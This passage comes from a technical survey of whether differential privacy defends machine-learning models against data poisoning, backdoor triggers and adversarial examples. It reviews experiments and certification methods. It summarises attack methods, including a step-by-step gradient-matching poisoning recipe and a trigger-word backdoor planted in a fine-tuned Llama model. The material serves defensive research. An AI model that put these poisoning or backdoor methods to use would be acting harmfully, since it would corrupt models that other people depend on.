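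A further reason, judging by their results, is that noise prevents even an attacker with complete control over the data from steering the learner precisely. When the attacker wanted particular parameters, the target was the model that ordinary logistic regression learns from the second set of points. Without noise, an attacker could reduce the cost to zero by replacing the whole training set with those points. With the noise for ε = 0.1, the cost was 2.12. The theorem ignores this protection. However, the same noise also pushes a model trained on clean data away from the right answer.

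No proof can tighten the theorem's limit for every private algorithm, because attacks on some algorithms reach it. The hospital in the opening example publishes a count of diabetes patients with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. If the true count is 100 and an attacker wants the published number to exceed 150, the chance is 0.34%. If the attacker falsely records ten healthy patients as diabetic, the true count rises to 110 and the chance to 0.92%. The chance grows by a factor of e, which is exactly the theorem's limit for ten records.

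Any improvement therefore has to come from studying particular learners. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) attempts this, using one framework to certify models against poisoning and to bound how sensitive their predictions are to changes in the data.

Later researchers differ on how loose the lower bound is for neural networks. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, call it loose and note that Ma and colleagues tested neither DP-SGD nor backdoors. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, extended the theorem to models that many users train together. They found their version of the bound generally close to the results of real attacks when the attacker controlled few records or users, or used a strong method. These findings are compatible because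 the bound falls exponentially with k and soon drops below anything an attack could achieve. When k is small, real attacks may be nearly as strong as the theorem allows.

The theorem can also expose false privacy claims. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) uses poisoning attacks to measure how private DP-SGD is in practice. Suppose ten poisoned records raise the probability of some result from 5% to 50%. With δ = 0, group privacy limits this increase to a factor of e^(10ε), so ε must be at least ln(10)/10, or about 0.23. A developer who claimed ε = 0.1 would have made a mistake in the proof or the code.

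### The average and the deployed model

The theorem limits an average over all the noise the learner might draw. The average is a suitable measure for the attacker, who has to design the poisoned records before training starts. But a hospital usually trains a model once and deploys the result, and it cannot tell from the average how much the attack changed that model. If the attacker's average cost has fallen by half, every training run may produce a model halfway to the attacker's goal, or some runs may produce a model that does exactly what the attacker wants while others produce one that hardly changes.

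The hospital can learn more from the probability of a bad model, as in the example of the mislabelled image. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) states the general rule for δ = 0, which was already well known. If a private algorithm fails with probability β on clean data, it fails with probability at most β/γ after an attacker changes ln(1/γ)/ε records. With ε = 0.1 and a failure rate of one in a million, an attacker who changes 46 records can raise the rate to at most one in 10,000. The hospital could reasonably trust a single model on that basis.

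Showing that failures are so rare is difficult. Mathematicians can prove it for some statistical estimates, but for a trained classifier, the hospital would have to estimate the failure rate from many training runs on data that it knows to be clean. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) argues that designers of private algorithms should pay more attention to success rates, since a very high one brings resistance to poisoning. Researchers often treat the success rate of a randomised algorithm as minor because anyone can run the algorithm again.

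Retraining also gives the attacker more chances. If poisoned training produces a bad model 2% of the time and a company retrains every month on the same poisoned records, the chance of at least one bad model in a year is about 22%.

In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) wanted a guarantee for each prediction, which the theorem does not provide. They trained 1,000 private models on each of two sets of small images and 500 on a third, then used the label that most models predicted. If one label leads by enough votes, the developer can issue a certificate, a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the prediction.

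To see how this works, suppose that at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, training produces a model that chooses "normal" for a patient with probability 90% and "abnormal" with probability 5%. After k changed records, "normal" keeps a probability of at least 0.9 × e^(−kε), and "abnormal" reaches at most 0.05 × e^(kε). "Normal" stays ahead as long as k is below

ln(0.9/0.05)/(2ε),

which is about 14.5. The certificate therefore covers up to 14 records. Xie and colleagues prove a version of this formula that also allows for δ. The 1,000 models serve to estimate the two probabilities, so the certificate allows for a small chance that the estimates are wrong.

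On a set of clothing images, Liu and colleagues report that 52% of predictions were correct and certified against 80 added or deleted records, compared with at most 27% for earlier methods. The 52% figure is doubtful because it relies on a new formula for group privacy that appears to be wrong. If every batch contains the whole dataset, the formula gives 80 records the same guarantee as one, although 80 clipped gradients can shift the sum 80 times as far as one can.

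These certificates protect the majority's prediction, not any single model, so the developer has to train and deploy the whole collection. The certificate depends on each model's ε, but the collection has a weaker privacy guarantee because anyone who sees all 1,000 models can combine information from them. If each model has ε = 0.1, basic composition guarantees only ε = 100 for the collection.

### A private model compared with itself

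The theorem measures the attacker's progress relative to J(D), the cost when the private learner trains on clean data. Oprea and Jagielski point out that Ma and colleagues did not compare their private models with ordinary ones. A learner that ignores its training data and picks a model at random would be useless to a hospital, but it satisfies DP with ε = 0 and is perfectly resistant by the theorem's standard, because no poisoned record can make it worse.

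A less extreme learner can mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose a private model trained on clean data misdiagnoses a group of patients 20% of the time. At ε = 0.1, one poisoned record can raise this to at most about 22%. But if an ordinary model would misdiagnose only 5% of them even after the same attack, the patients would be safer without DP, because the noise it adds causes more errors than the poisoned record could.

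Xie and colleagues observed a related effect when they certified predictions. Moderately strong privacy increased the number of attackers their models could tolerate, but very strong privacy reduced it, probably because the noise lowered the models' confidence in the right label.

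## Whether noise or clipping stops poisoning

Oprea and Jagielski compared private models with ordinary ones trained on the same poisoned data, a comparison missing from Ma and colleagues' experiments. They accept that the theorem on expected cost is still useful to an organisation that must use DP for another reason, such as a regulation.

### Noise without clipping

Oprea and Jagielski use two measures. Both rely on a model's loss on an example, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The first measure is vulnerability:

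vulnerability = (L_defended − L_clean) / (L_poisoned − L_clean).

Here, L_clean and L_poisoned are the ordinary model's losses on the attacker's target after training on clean and poisoned data, and L_defended is the defended model's loss on the same target after training on the same poisoned data. A vulnerability of 0 means the defence has undone the attack, 1 means it has made no difference, and anything above 1 means it has made the attack's effect on the target worse.

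The second measure, friendly fire, is the probability that a defence raises the loss on other examples by more than a chosen threshold. A defence can do this even if nobody has poisoned the data.

The attacker in these experiments wants the model to misclassify one test image, and replaces five training examples with copies of that image under the wrong label. Oprea and Jagielski used logistic regressions that told handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST, and made them private with objective perturbation, which adds noise but doesn't clip. As ε grows, this method turns into ordinary training, so the comparison isolates the effect of DP.

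Stronger privacy increased median vulnerability, from 9.23 at ε = 2 to 16.52 at ε = 1 and 27.28 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.5, private training on clean data also had a median 37% probability of raising the loss by more than 0.1.

The vulnerability ratio can be very large when the attack is weak. Five poisoned images among more than 11,000 do little harm to an ordinary model. If they raise its loss on the target from 0.10 to 0.12, and a private model's loss from 0.62 to 0.64, the private model's vulnerability is 27. Yet the attack added only 0.02 to each loss, and the noise caused the rest of the increase from 0.10 to 0.64. Oprea and Jagielski would answer that it makes no difference to the misclassified person whether poisoning or privacy caused the error. That is a good reason not to add DP as a defence, but it does not mean that DP makes attackers 27 times more powerful.

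They also found that noise and poisoning tend to harm the same examples. They trained 250 private models and recorded how often these classified each target correctly. The targets the models got wrong most often were usually those on which one poisoned example did the most damage to an ordinary model. The correlation between accuracy and damage was −0.83 on MNIST and −0.96 on the circle of points from Ma and colleagues' experiments (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This is probably because both do the most harm to unusual examples, which have few similar training examples to support the right answer.

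### Clipping without noise

Oprea and Jagielski then trained models with the clipping step of DP-SGD but none of its noise, so these models had no privacy guarantee. The table compares the two sets of MNIST results. The undefended models were 100% accurate in the first experiment and 95.7% accurate in the second.

| Training method | Accuracy | Median vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only, ε = 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 |
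| Noise only, ε = 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 |
| Noise only, ε = 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 |

The clipped model was less vulnerable than the ordinary one in 45% of cases at C = 0.1, 60% at C = 0.2, and 50% at C = 0.4. Clipping also caused much less friendly fire than the noise did.

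This is weak evidence that clipping is a good defence. The experiment had only 20 targets, so 60% is 12 of them, and 20 coin tosses will give at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. At C = 0.2, a quarter of the targets still had a vulnerability above 2. The results show more clearly that clipping did far less harm than noise.

Oprea and Jagielski conclude that DP itself does not defend against poisoning, and that private algorithms resist it when they contain a robust component. Designers have good reason to include one because it can lower an algorithm's sensitivity, and therefore the noise it needs. A trimmed mean, for example, does this by discarding the highest and lowest values before averaging. In DP-SGD, the robust component is clipping.

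### One long gradient or many short ones

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) compared the gradients of clean and poisoned examples to see why clipping might help. One test laid pictures of coats over pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". The gradients of these images were longer than those of clean images and pointed against them. A poisoned example contradicts what the model has learned from the rest of the data, so the model's error on it is large. Another test put a white square, the trigger for a backdoor, in the corner of 1% of the images and labelled them all "coat". The differences in gradients faded as the model learned the trigger, so clipping probably affects a backdoor most early in training.

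Suppose clean gradients have a length of 1 and a poisoned one has a length of 7.5. Without clipping, the poisoned example moves the model as much as seven or eight clean ones. Clipping at C = 1 reduces its influence to that of one clean example, but an attacker can recover the lost influence by adding eight such examples.

Hong and colleagues retrained a model of customers' purchases on data containing one poisoned record, designed to make the model misclassify a chosen customer. Clipping at a length of C = 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%. When the attacker could add several records, the attack succeeded at least about 95% of the time at every clipping length, but the average number of records needed rose from 1.1 at C = 8 to 5.4 at C = 0.1.

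Enough noise did stop the attacker with several records, reducing the success rate to 7%, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. Noise was more useful in a test with small photographs and a single poisoned image. Clipping alone reduced the attack's success rate from 50% to 21%, and the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Combining clipping and noise gave the same protection with a 15% loss of accuracy.

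Hong and colleagues also tested attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. Adding 40% as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones to the training set lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 2.8% and a clipped model's by 1.1%. Clipping with added noise led to a larger loss than clipping alone. Neither clipping nor noise helped against a stronger attack, which lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 18%. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic because its 4,320 poisoned images were copies of only three pictures, and a developer who checked for duplicates would notice them.

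Many of these defences used so little noise that their privacy guarantee was meaningless. In one case, the guarantee did not cover the poisoned record. Hong and colleagues trained the purchase model with DP on clean data, then retrained it without DP on the poisoned data. The one-record attack succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that had never been trained with DP. The first stage had evidently made the model harder to poison, although nothing limited the poisoned gradient in the second stage.

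### An attack that matches directions

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that does not need large gradients or wrong labels. In one example, the attacker wants a model to classify a particular photograph of an otter as a Labrador.

1. Take a model trained on clean data, and compute the gradient that the otter photograph would produce if its label were "Labrador".
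2. Choose a small share of the real Labrador photographs in the training set, and add up their gradients.
3. Change the pixels of these photographs slightly, so that the sum points as nearly as possible in the same direction as the otter's gradient. The changes are too small for most people to notice, and the labels stay correct.
4. Repeat the process from several random starting points and keep the best set of photographs.

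Training on these photographs moves the model towards the attacker's goal, even though the training data doesn't include the otter. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, altering 500 training images (1% of them) made the attack succeed 90% of the time. Clipping should help less here than against a single poisoned record, because it shortens a gradient without changing its direction and the attacker has spread the influence over all 500 images.

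Geiping and colleagues found that strong DP was the only existing defence that even partly worked, but reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than 20 percentage points. Outlier filters could not find the poisoned images because they were too similar to clean ones.

Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) report in *DP-InstaHide* that the same attack succeeded against DP-SGD 86% of the time, an even worse result. But their version clipped the gradient of each whole batch, which shrinks clean and poisoned gradients by the same factor, so a poisoned example keeps its share of the influence. The result is therefore weak evidence about real DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient separately.

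Borgnia and colleagues' defence replaces each training image with the average of several images and averages the labels too. With four images in each mix, the attack's success rate fell to 5%, but an attacker who knew about the mixing still succeeded 55% of the time. The researchers stopped this attacker completely by combining Laplace noise with a technique that creates several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

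They also proved that mixing strengthens the privacy guarantee that noise provides. If a developer mixes k images at a time from a set of n, adds Laplace noise of scale s and produces T mixed images, then

ε = T · ln(1 − k/n + (k/n) · e^(1/(ks))).

For 50,000 images mixed four at a time, with a noise scale of 16/255 of the full brightness range, the formula gives an ε of about 211. Even this assumes that the pixel differences between any two images add up to at most 1, but for CIFAR-10 images they can add up to 3,072. If the defence works well, this privacy guarantee is too weak to explain why.

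### Backdoors that private training did stop

Razmi and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about DP-SGD. They put a small patch in the corner of some images from one class, the base class, and relabelled them as another, the target class. The attack succeeds on a test image if the patch makes the model classify the image as the target class. When half of the base class carried the patch, the attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model succeeded 98.1% of the time, and the model was 91.2% accurate on clean images.

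More noise reduced both attack success and accuracy. But with the noise fixed, a shorter clipping length helped the defender at some learning rates and the attacker at others. Razmi and colleagues suspect that with heavy clipping and a low learning rate, the model failed to learn what the ordinary images looked like but still learned the conspicuous, repeated patch. A developer who does not know the attack therefore has no reliable way to choose the clipping length.

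At ε = 1, the attack failed entirely when at most 10% of the base class carried the patch, and accuracy was about 10% lower than without DP. As the poisoned share grew, attack success rose, while accuracy barely changed. The next table shows each method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the largest ε that kept attack success at or below 1%, with 10% of the base class poisoned.

| Method | ε | Accuracy | Training time |
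|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7% | 140 seconds |
| ALIBI (label DP) | 2 | 89.5% | 59 seconds |
| LP-2ST (label DP) | 0.9 | 79.9% | 58 seconds |
| PATE without noise | no guarantee | 85.0% | 220 seconds |

Label DP protects only the labels, so neighbouring datasets differ in the label of one example. ALIBI adds Laplace noise to the labels and then estimates the true ones during training. LP-2ST sometimes replaces a label with a random one, and trains in two stages so that the first-stage model can narrow the set of labels to choose from. Razmi and colleagues expected label DP to work against backdoors because they depend on the link between the patch and a false label. That reasoning does not apply to *Witches' Brew*, where the labels are correct.

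### A vote that works best without noise

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) introduced PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. Razmi and colleagues used the version in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), which works roughly as follows.

1. Split the private data into separate parts and train one model, called a teacher, on each part.
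2. Show every teacher an unlabelled public image and count their votes for each label.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the counts. If the leading label has enough votes, attach it to the image, and otherwise discard the image.
4. Train a new model, the student, on the labelled public images. Release only the student.

Each private record affects one teacher and therefore at most one vote, which the noise can hide. The CIFAR-10 experiments with 200 teachers gave each teacher about 200 images. Even when half of the base class carried the patch, only about ten of each teacher's images did. The teachers often disagreed about images with the patch, and the rule in step 3 discarded many of these images before the student could learn from them.

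This defense worked best without noise. Noise strong enough to stop the backdoor greatly reduced accuracy and still left ε at 4. Without noise, a high voting threshold lowered the attack's success and hardly affected accuracy. The protection came from splitting the data among separate teachers and from the threshold, neither of which gives a DP guarantee by itself. An attacker who poisons k private records can corrupt at most k teachers, whether or not the developer adds noise to the votes.

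This advantage disappears when the developer also wants privacy. In the table, DP-SGD was more accurate than PATE at the same level of protection, and it had a privacy guarantee of ε = 2.

### Why the studies disagree

The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. If a private model gives the correct label a probability of 60% instead of 95%, its loss rises from 0.05 to 0.51. Oprea and Jagielski count this as harm, but it doesn't affect Razmi and colleagues' success rate because the model still gives the right answer. Razmi and colleagues also count an attack as failed if the model gives the image a wrong label other than the one the attacker wanted. The attacker has failed in that case, but a patient would still get a wrong diagnosis.

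The models differed too. Geiping and colleagues trained a neural network from scratch, which is when DP reduces accuracy the most. Razmi and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and adjusted only its final layers for CIFAR-10. These two datasets overlap, which Tramèr and colleagues criticised. The overlap helps explain why DP-SGD could stop a backdoor while lowering accuracy by less than three percentage points in the Razmi study, but lowered it by more than 20 points in the Geiping study. A hospital whose images differ greatly from public photographs should expect the larger loss.

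Oprea and Jagielski mention earlier work on neural networks in which noise gave some protection beyond clipping. They could not explain this extra protection, but suggest that noise may affect the training of large networks in ways that it does not affect logistic regression.

The attacks also varied in strength. A few images with a crude patch are easier to resist than 500 images whose gradients all point towards the attacker's goal. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) show in *Amulet* how much an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records alone. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training texts and gave those altered texts the same label. The table shows how often the model then gave that label to new texts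 containing the word.

| Poisoned texts | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD looked like an excellent defence against 67 poisoned texts but a useless one against 3,367, so testing only one of these amounts would be misleading. The ordinary model was about 96% accurate. Private training lowered accuracy by up to 2 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε = 1.

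Waheed and colleagues say that this pattern follows the theorem on expected cost, because protection falls as the number of poisoned records grows, but the numbers fit poorly. If we ignore δ, the theorem would allow an attacker to raise the success rate from 1.3% to 98.6% with five records at ε = 1, or with one record at ε = 8. In the experiment, 67 records were not enough in either case. The two values of ε also gave almost the same protection, although the theorem's limits for them are very different. Clipping, which both versions used, may therefore have provided much of the protection. Waheed and colleagues did not test clipping separately, so the smaller amount of noise may also have been enough.

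ONION, a defence with no privacy guarantee, deletes words that a language model scores as out of place. In tests, it kept the attack's success rate at about 8% regardless of the number of poisoned texts, and reduced accuracy by roughly two points. The attack succeeded less often against DP-SGD than against ONION with 67 poisoned texts, but far more often with 3,367. But ONION depends on the trigger being an odd word, and an attacker could probably get past it by using an ordinary phrase as the trigger.

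### Separating the two parts

More recent experiments support the idea that clipping limits the influence of bad examples. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) studies a training method that estimates gradients by making small random changes to the parameters. When the researchers mislabelled some of the data at random, the clipped models did better than the unclipped ones, and the gap widened until half of the labels were wrong. The mislabelled examples had larger gradient estimates, so the algorithm clipped them more often. Beyond 50%, it began to clip the correct examples instead, and the benefit disappeared. The experiment tested only random errors, but a deliberate attacker can choose examples that clipping affects less.

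*Laplace Sample Information* (2025) measures how much information each example contributes to a trained model. Clipping reduced the contribution of the most influential examples in CIFAR-10, while noise had no visible effect. Noise is as likely to push a parameter up as down, so it doesn't change an example's average contribution, which matters to an attacker who wants to shift the model in one direction.

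Noise matters more than clipping for protecting secrets in training data, while the reverse is true for stopping poisoning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted strings in the training data of four language models, then tried to make the models reproduce them. With clipping alone, a string had to appear more often before some models would reproduce it, but strings that appeared many times still leaked. With full DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the models reproduced the strings at any frequency tested, although the noise made the models less useful. A developer who keeps the clipping and removes the noise, as the poisoning results might suggest, would lose most of this protection.

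*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on GPT-2 that, like those in *Truth Serum*, uses poisoning to extract secrets. The attacker ranks candidate secrets by how the model's loss changes around each one. Under DP-SGD, the true secret never ranked in the top 100 without poisoning, but poisoning moved it to first place when the noise was low. Noise strong enough to prevent this made the model unusable.

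The paper argues that DP-SGD limits each record's influence on the parameters but not on the shape of the loss around them. But the DP guarantee also covers the loss, because an attacker calculates it from the finished parameters, and later processing cannot weaken DP. If the attack reliably identifies the secret, either the low-noise models had a large ε or the secret appeared in several training records.

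## Attackers who also change the input when the model is used

An attacker who uses a backdoor changes the training data and later adds the trigger to an input. DP-SGD stopped some backdoors in the tests above, but its guarantee covers only the changes to the training records.

The definition of DP compares models trained on neighbouring datasets and given the same input, so it doesn't limit how much one model's answer can change when the input changes. Suppose a developer ignores the training data and publishes a fixed rule that labels a photograph "normal" if its top-left pixel is bright and "abnormal" if it is dark. The rule satisfies DP with ε = 0, and no poisoned record can affect it, yet an attacker can reverse any prediction by altering that pixel.

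### Private models under attack

Researchers call the altered input in a test-time attack an adversarial example. Attackers often find the change with a gradient. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's error, but the attacker leaves them alone, calculates how the error depends on the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, moving every pixel by the same small amount η:

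x′ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ loss).

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps every pixel within η of its original value.

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, ran both attacks on small networks that classify the handwritten digits in MNIST. They trained one network normally and another using DP-SGD with ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The table shows the networks' accuracy after 40 steps of projected gradient descent. Changes to the input are measured on a scale where 1 would turn a black pixel white.

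| Largest change to a pixel | Ordinary model | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The private model was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model on clean images and almost 20 points less accurate under a weak attack. Stronger attacks defeated both models. The private model was also less accurate on images distorted in ways that no attacker had designed. On images with artificial fog, the ordinary model was right 92% of the time and the private one 27%. Across 31 kinds of distortion, the ordinary model averaged 91% and the private one 75%.

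One explanation is that private training leaves images closer to the point where the model changes its label. Tursynbek and colleagues estimated that the average distance to that point was about 16% shorter for the private model. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it was about 11% shorter.

### Robustness that another attack removes

When the clipping length C was large, some of Tursynbek and colleagues' private models seemed to resist strong attacks better than the ordinary model did. DP-SGD adds noise with standard deviation σC, so a larger C means more noise, and they suggested that this noise had helped training find a more robust model.

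In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) repeated the experiment, added two other attacks, and found a less reassuring explanation. The boundary attack needs no gradients. It starts from an image that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original in random steps, keeping only the steps after which the label is still wrong. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Both measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

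| Training of the MNIST model | Boundary attack's success with changes of length 1 | Length the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to succeed every time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 1.20 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 21.6% | 1.37 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 86.9% | 0.45 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 2, C = 10 | 98.3% | 0.29 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 2, C = 7, fewer passes | 82.7% | 1.82 |

The boundary attack fooled the model with σ = 2 and C = 10 almost every time, although the model had looked robust against projected gradient descent, which stopped making progress after about ten steps. Many of the model's internal gradients were exactly zero, and the others were up to 20 times as large as the ordinary model's. Such gradients give an attacker little useful direction even though harmful changes exist close to the image, a problem researchers call gradient masking. It affected even the Carlini–Wagner attack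 in the last row of the table, where the model appears more robust than the ordinary one.

A developer can test for masking. If the gradients are useful, more steps and larger changes should make an attack more successful, attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that do not, and an attack with no limit on the change should always succeed. A failed gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness until the developer has made these checks. An attacker can avoid a masked model's gradients by using a different model to design the images. Boenisch and colleagues found that images designed to fool ordinary models fooled private models more often than images designed to fool private models fooled ordinary ones.

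We cannot infer a model's robustness from its privacy budget. Of the two models with σ = 1.3, one was about as hard to fool as the ordinary model and the other was far easier to fool. Both have the same ε and δ, because the privacy guarantee depends on σ and not on C.

Private training does not always make a model fragile, either. With C = 1, fooling the private model in the table took a larger Carlini–Wagner change than fooling the ordinary one, though the change was smaller for a network with a different design. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) is more optimistic than the two earlier studies, which tested small networks. But DP does not require robustness, so any robustness has to come from the particular training method.

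### Pixels as records

The mathematics of DP can provide a guarantee against adversarial examples if a developer applies it to the input. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Two images are neighbours if the difference between them has a length of at most L. The paper's method, PixelDP, adds noise each time the model classifies an image, so that neighbouring images produce similar distributions of scores.

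The noise can go into the image itself or into an early layer of the network. Later processing cannot weaken DP, so the guarantee carries through to the final scores without any analysis of the remaining layers. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation must be

√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · ΔL/ε,

where Δ is the most that the layers before the noise can magnify a change. If the developer adds noise directly to the pixels, Δ is 1.

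Let p₁ be the average score of the leading label over many draws of the noise, and p₂ that of the runner-up. By the definition of DP, an attacker can reduce the leading score to no less than (p₁ − δ)/e^ε and raise the other to no more than e^ε · p₂ + δ. The label is therefore safe if

p₁ > e^(2ε) · p₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

Lecuyer and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.56, which is below 0.9, so the prediction gets a certificate. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.92, which is above 0.8, so the prediction gets no certificate, although an attack may still fail.

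On ImageNet, one version of PixelDP lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 68.3%. For 59% of test images, its prediction was correct and certified against changes of length below 0.09. Each image has 268,203 colour values, and changing one of them by 9% of its range is enough to reach that limit. PixelDP did better against a real attack than the certificate guaranteed. With changes of length 0.5, its accuracy stayed above 60%, while the ordinary model's fell to 11%.

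Certifying a prediction with PixelDP took about 300 draws of noise and 42 times as long as making one ordinary prediction. Developers also have to train the network with the noise, because without it almost no predictions were both correct and certified. PixelDP does not protect the training data. Lecuyer and colleagues call their use of DP "orthogonal" to private training, and they assume that nobody has poisoned the model.

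### Why a backdoor needs a joint certificate

Suppose a hospital uses a model to classify photographs of skin, and an attacker wants it to miss a cancer whenever a small mark appears in the picture. A poisoning certificate for a patient's photograph guarantees that changing R training records could not change its label. That guarantee does not cover this attack, because a backdoored model labels the original photograph correctly and mislabels it only after the attacker adds the mark. A PixelDP certificate does not cover the attack either, because it applies to changes in the photograph while the model stays the same, and poisoning changes the model.

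*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a method for certifying that no attacker can alter a prediction by changing up to R training records and also moving the input by a distance of up to ρ. The hospital does not need clean data to use such a certificate. If the attacker stayed within these limits, the clean data and the unmarked photograph are within the same limits of the data and photograph the hospital has, so they would have led to the same certified label.

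The method adds randomness to both training and prediction, then measures how much the two sources together could hide.

1. Calculate a privacy profile for training. A guarantee with one ε and one δ is a single point, and the profile δ(ε) is the whole curve, giving the smallest valid δ for every ε. The neighbouring datasets here differ in R added or removed records, so there is no need to start from one record and apply group privacy.
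2. Calculate a second profile for prediction, in which Gaussian noise hides a change of length ρ in the input.
3. Combine the two profiles. For any outcome, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities with and without the attack. The losses from training and prediction add up, so software can calculate the distribution of their sum and convert it into one profile.
4. Train many models, run them on noisy copies of the input, and count the labels. Use the counts to calculate a lower confidence limit p₁ for the leading label's probability and an upper limit p₂ for the runner-up's.
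5. Certify the prediction if

max_ε e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max_ε e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The test in step 5 follows from the definition of DP in the same way as PixelDP's test. The first maximum is the lowest probability an attacker could give the leading label. The second is 1 minus the highest probability they could give the runner-up. Their sum exceeds 1 only if the leading label stays ahead even in the worst case.

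Using the whole curve greatly lowers the probability that the leading label needs. With two labels, PixelDP's test at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 requires a probability above 90.3%. The new test requires only 65.3% for the same Gaussian noise and the same change to the input.

For DP-SGD, step 1 has to account for the random number of changed records in each batch. It also treats each mix of additions and removals separately, which gives a tighter result than treating them all alike. An attacker limited to ten changes has 11 possible mixes, from ten additions to ten removals, and the prediction must pass the test for all of them.

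### Models trained on separate parts of the data

The calculation is simpler for Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence against poisoning from Levine and Feizi (2020). The developer divides the training data into N separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each, and uses the label that most models predict. As with PATE's teachers, adding or removing R records can corrupt at most R models.

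Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 added training images, and at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) refined the method and increased the certified share by up to 3.05% on MNIST and 3.87% on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy. Neither method covers an attacker who also changes the input when the model is used.

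To include that attacker, the 2026 paper treats the vote as a random choice of one model. With probability R/N the choice falls on a corrupted model, which may do anything. Otherwise the model is clean, and only the noise on the input matters. The combined profile for ε ≥ 0 is therefore

δ_total = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_input.

Suppose there are 100 parts and the attacker changes ten records, so R/N is 0.1. If the attacker also moves the input by half the standard deviation of the noise, δ_input is 0.197 at ε = 0. Then

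δ_total = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.197 = 0.278.

At ε = 0, this means that the attack can raise or lower any label's probability by at most 27.8 percentage points. The leading label could lose that much while the runner-up gains it, so a lead of more than 55.5 points is enough to keep the leading label ahead. With two labels, the leading one would need at least 77.8% of the votes, counted over all the models and many draws of noise. Trying other values of ε lowers the requirement to 76.5%.

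If the input does not change, δ_total is 0.1 and the required lead is 20 points. This agrees with a simple vote count, because ten models that change their votes can close a gap of 20 votes. The table shows the share of votes that the leading label must exceed when there are two labels and 100 parts.

| Training records changed | Input unchanged | Input moved by half the noise's standard deviation | Input moved by the full standard deviation |
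|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 70.0% | 83.5% | 92.5% |

The paper counts replacing a record as one change, but the old and new versions may belong to different parts and so affect two models. Defending against ten such replacements requires the protection shown for 20 changes.

Splitting the training data into more parts would reduce each changed record's share of the vote but leave each model with less to learn from. With 100 parts, each CIFAR-10 model has only 500 training images. The paper's experiments partly avoid this problem by starting from a network trained on ImageNet, whose categories largely overlap with those of CIFAR-10.

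The formula uses the mathematics of DP but doesn't protect anyone's privacy. With 100 parts, δ is 1% for a single changed record, while the usual advice for a dataset of 50,000 records is to keep δ far below 0.002%. A developer who also needs privacy has to use DP-SGD.

### The error in an earlier certificate

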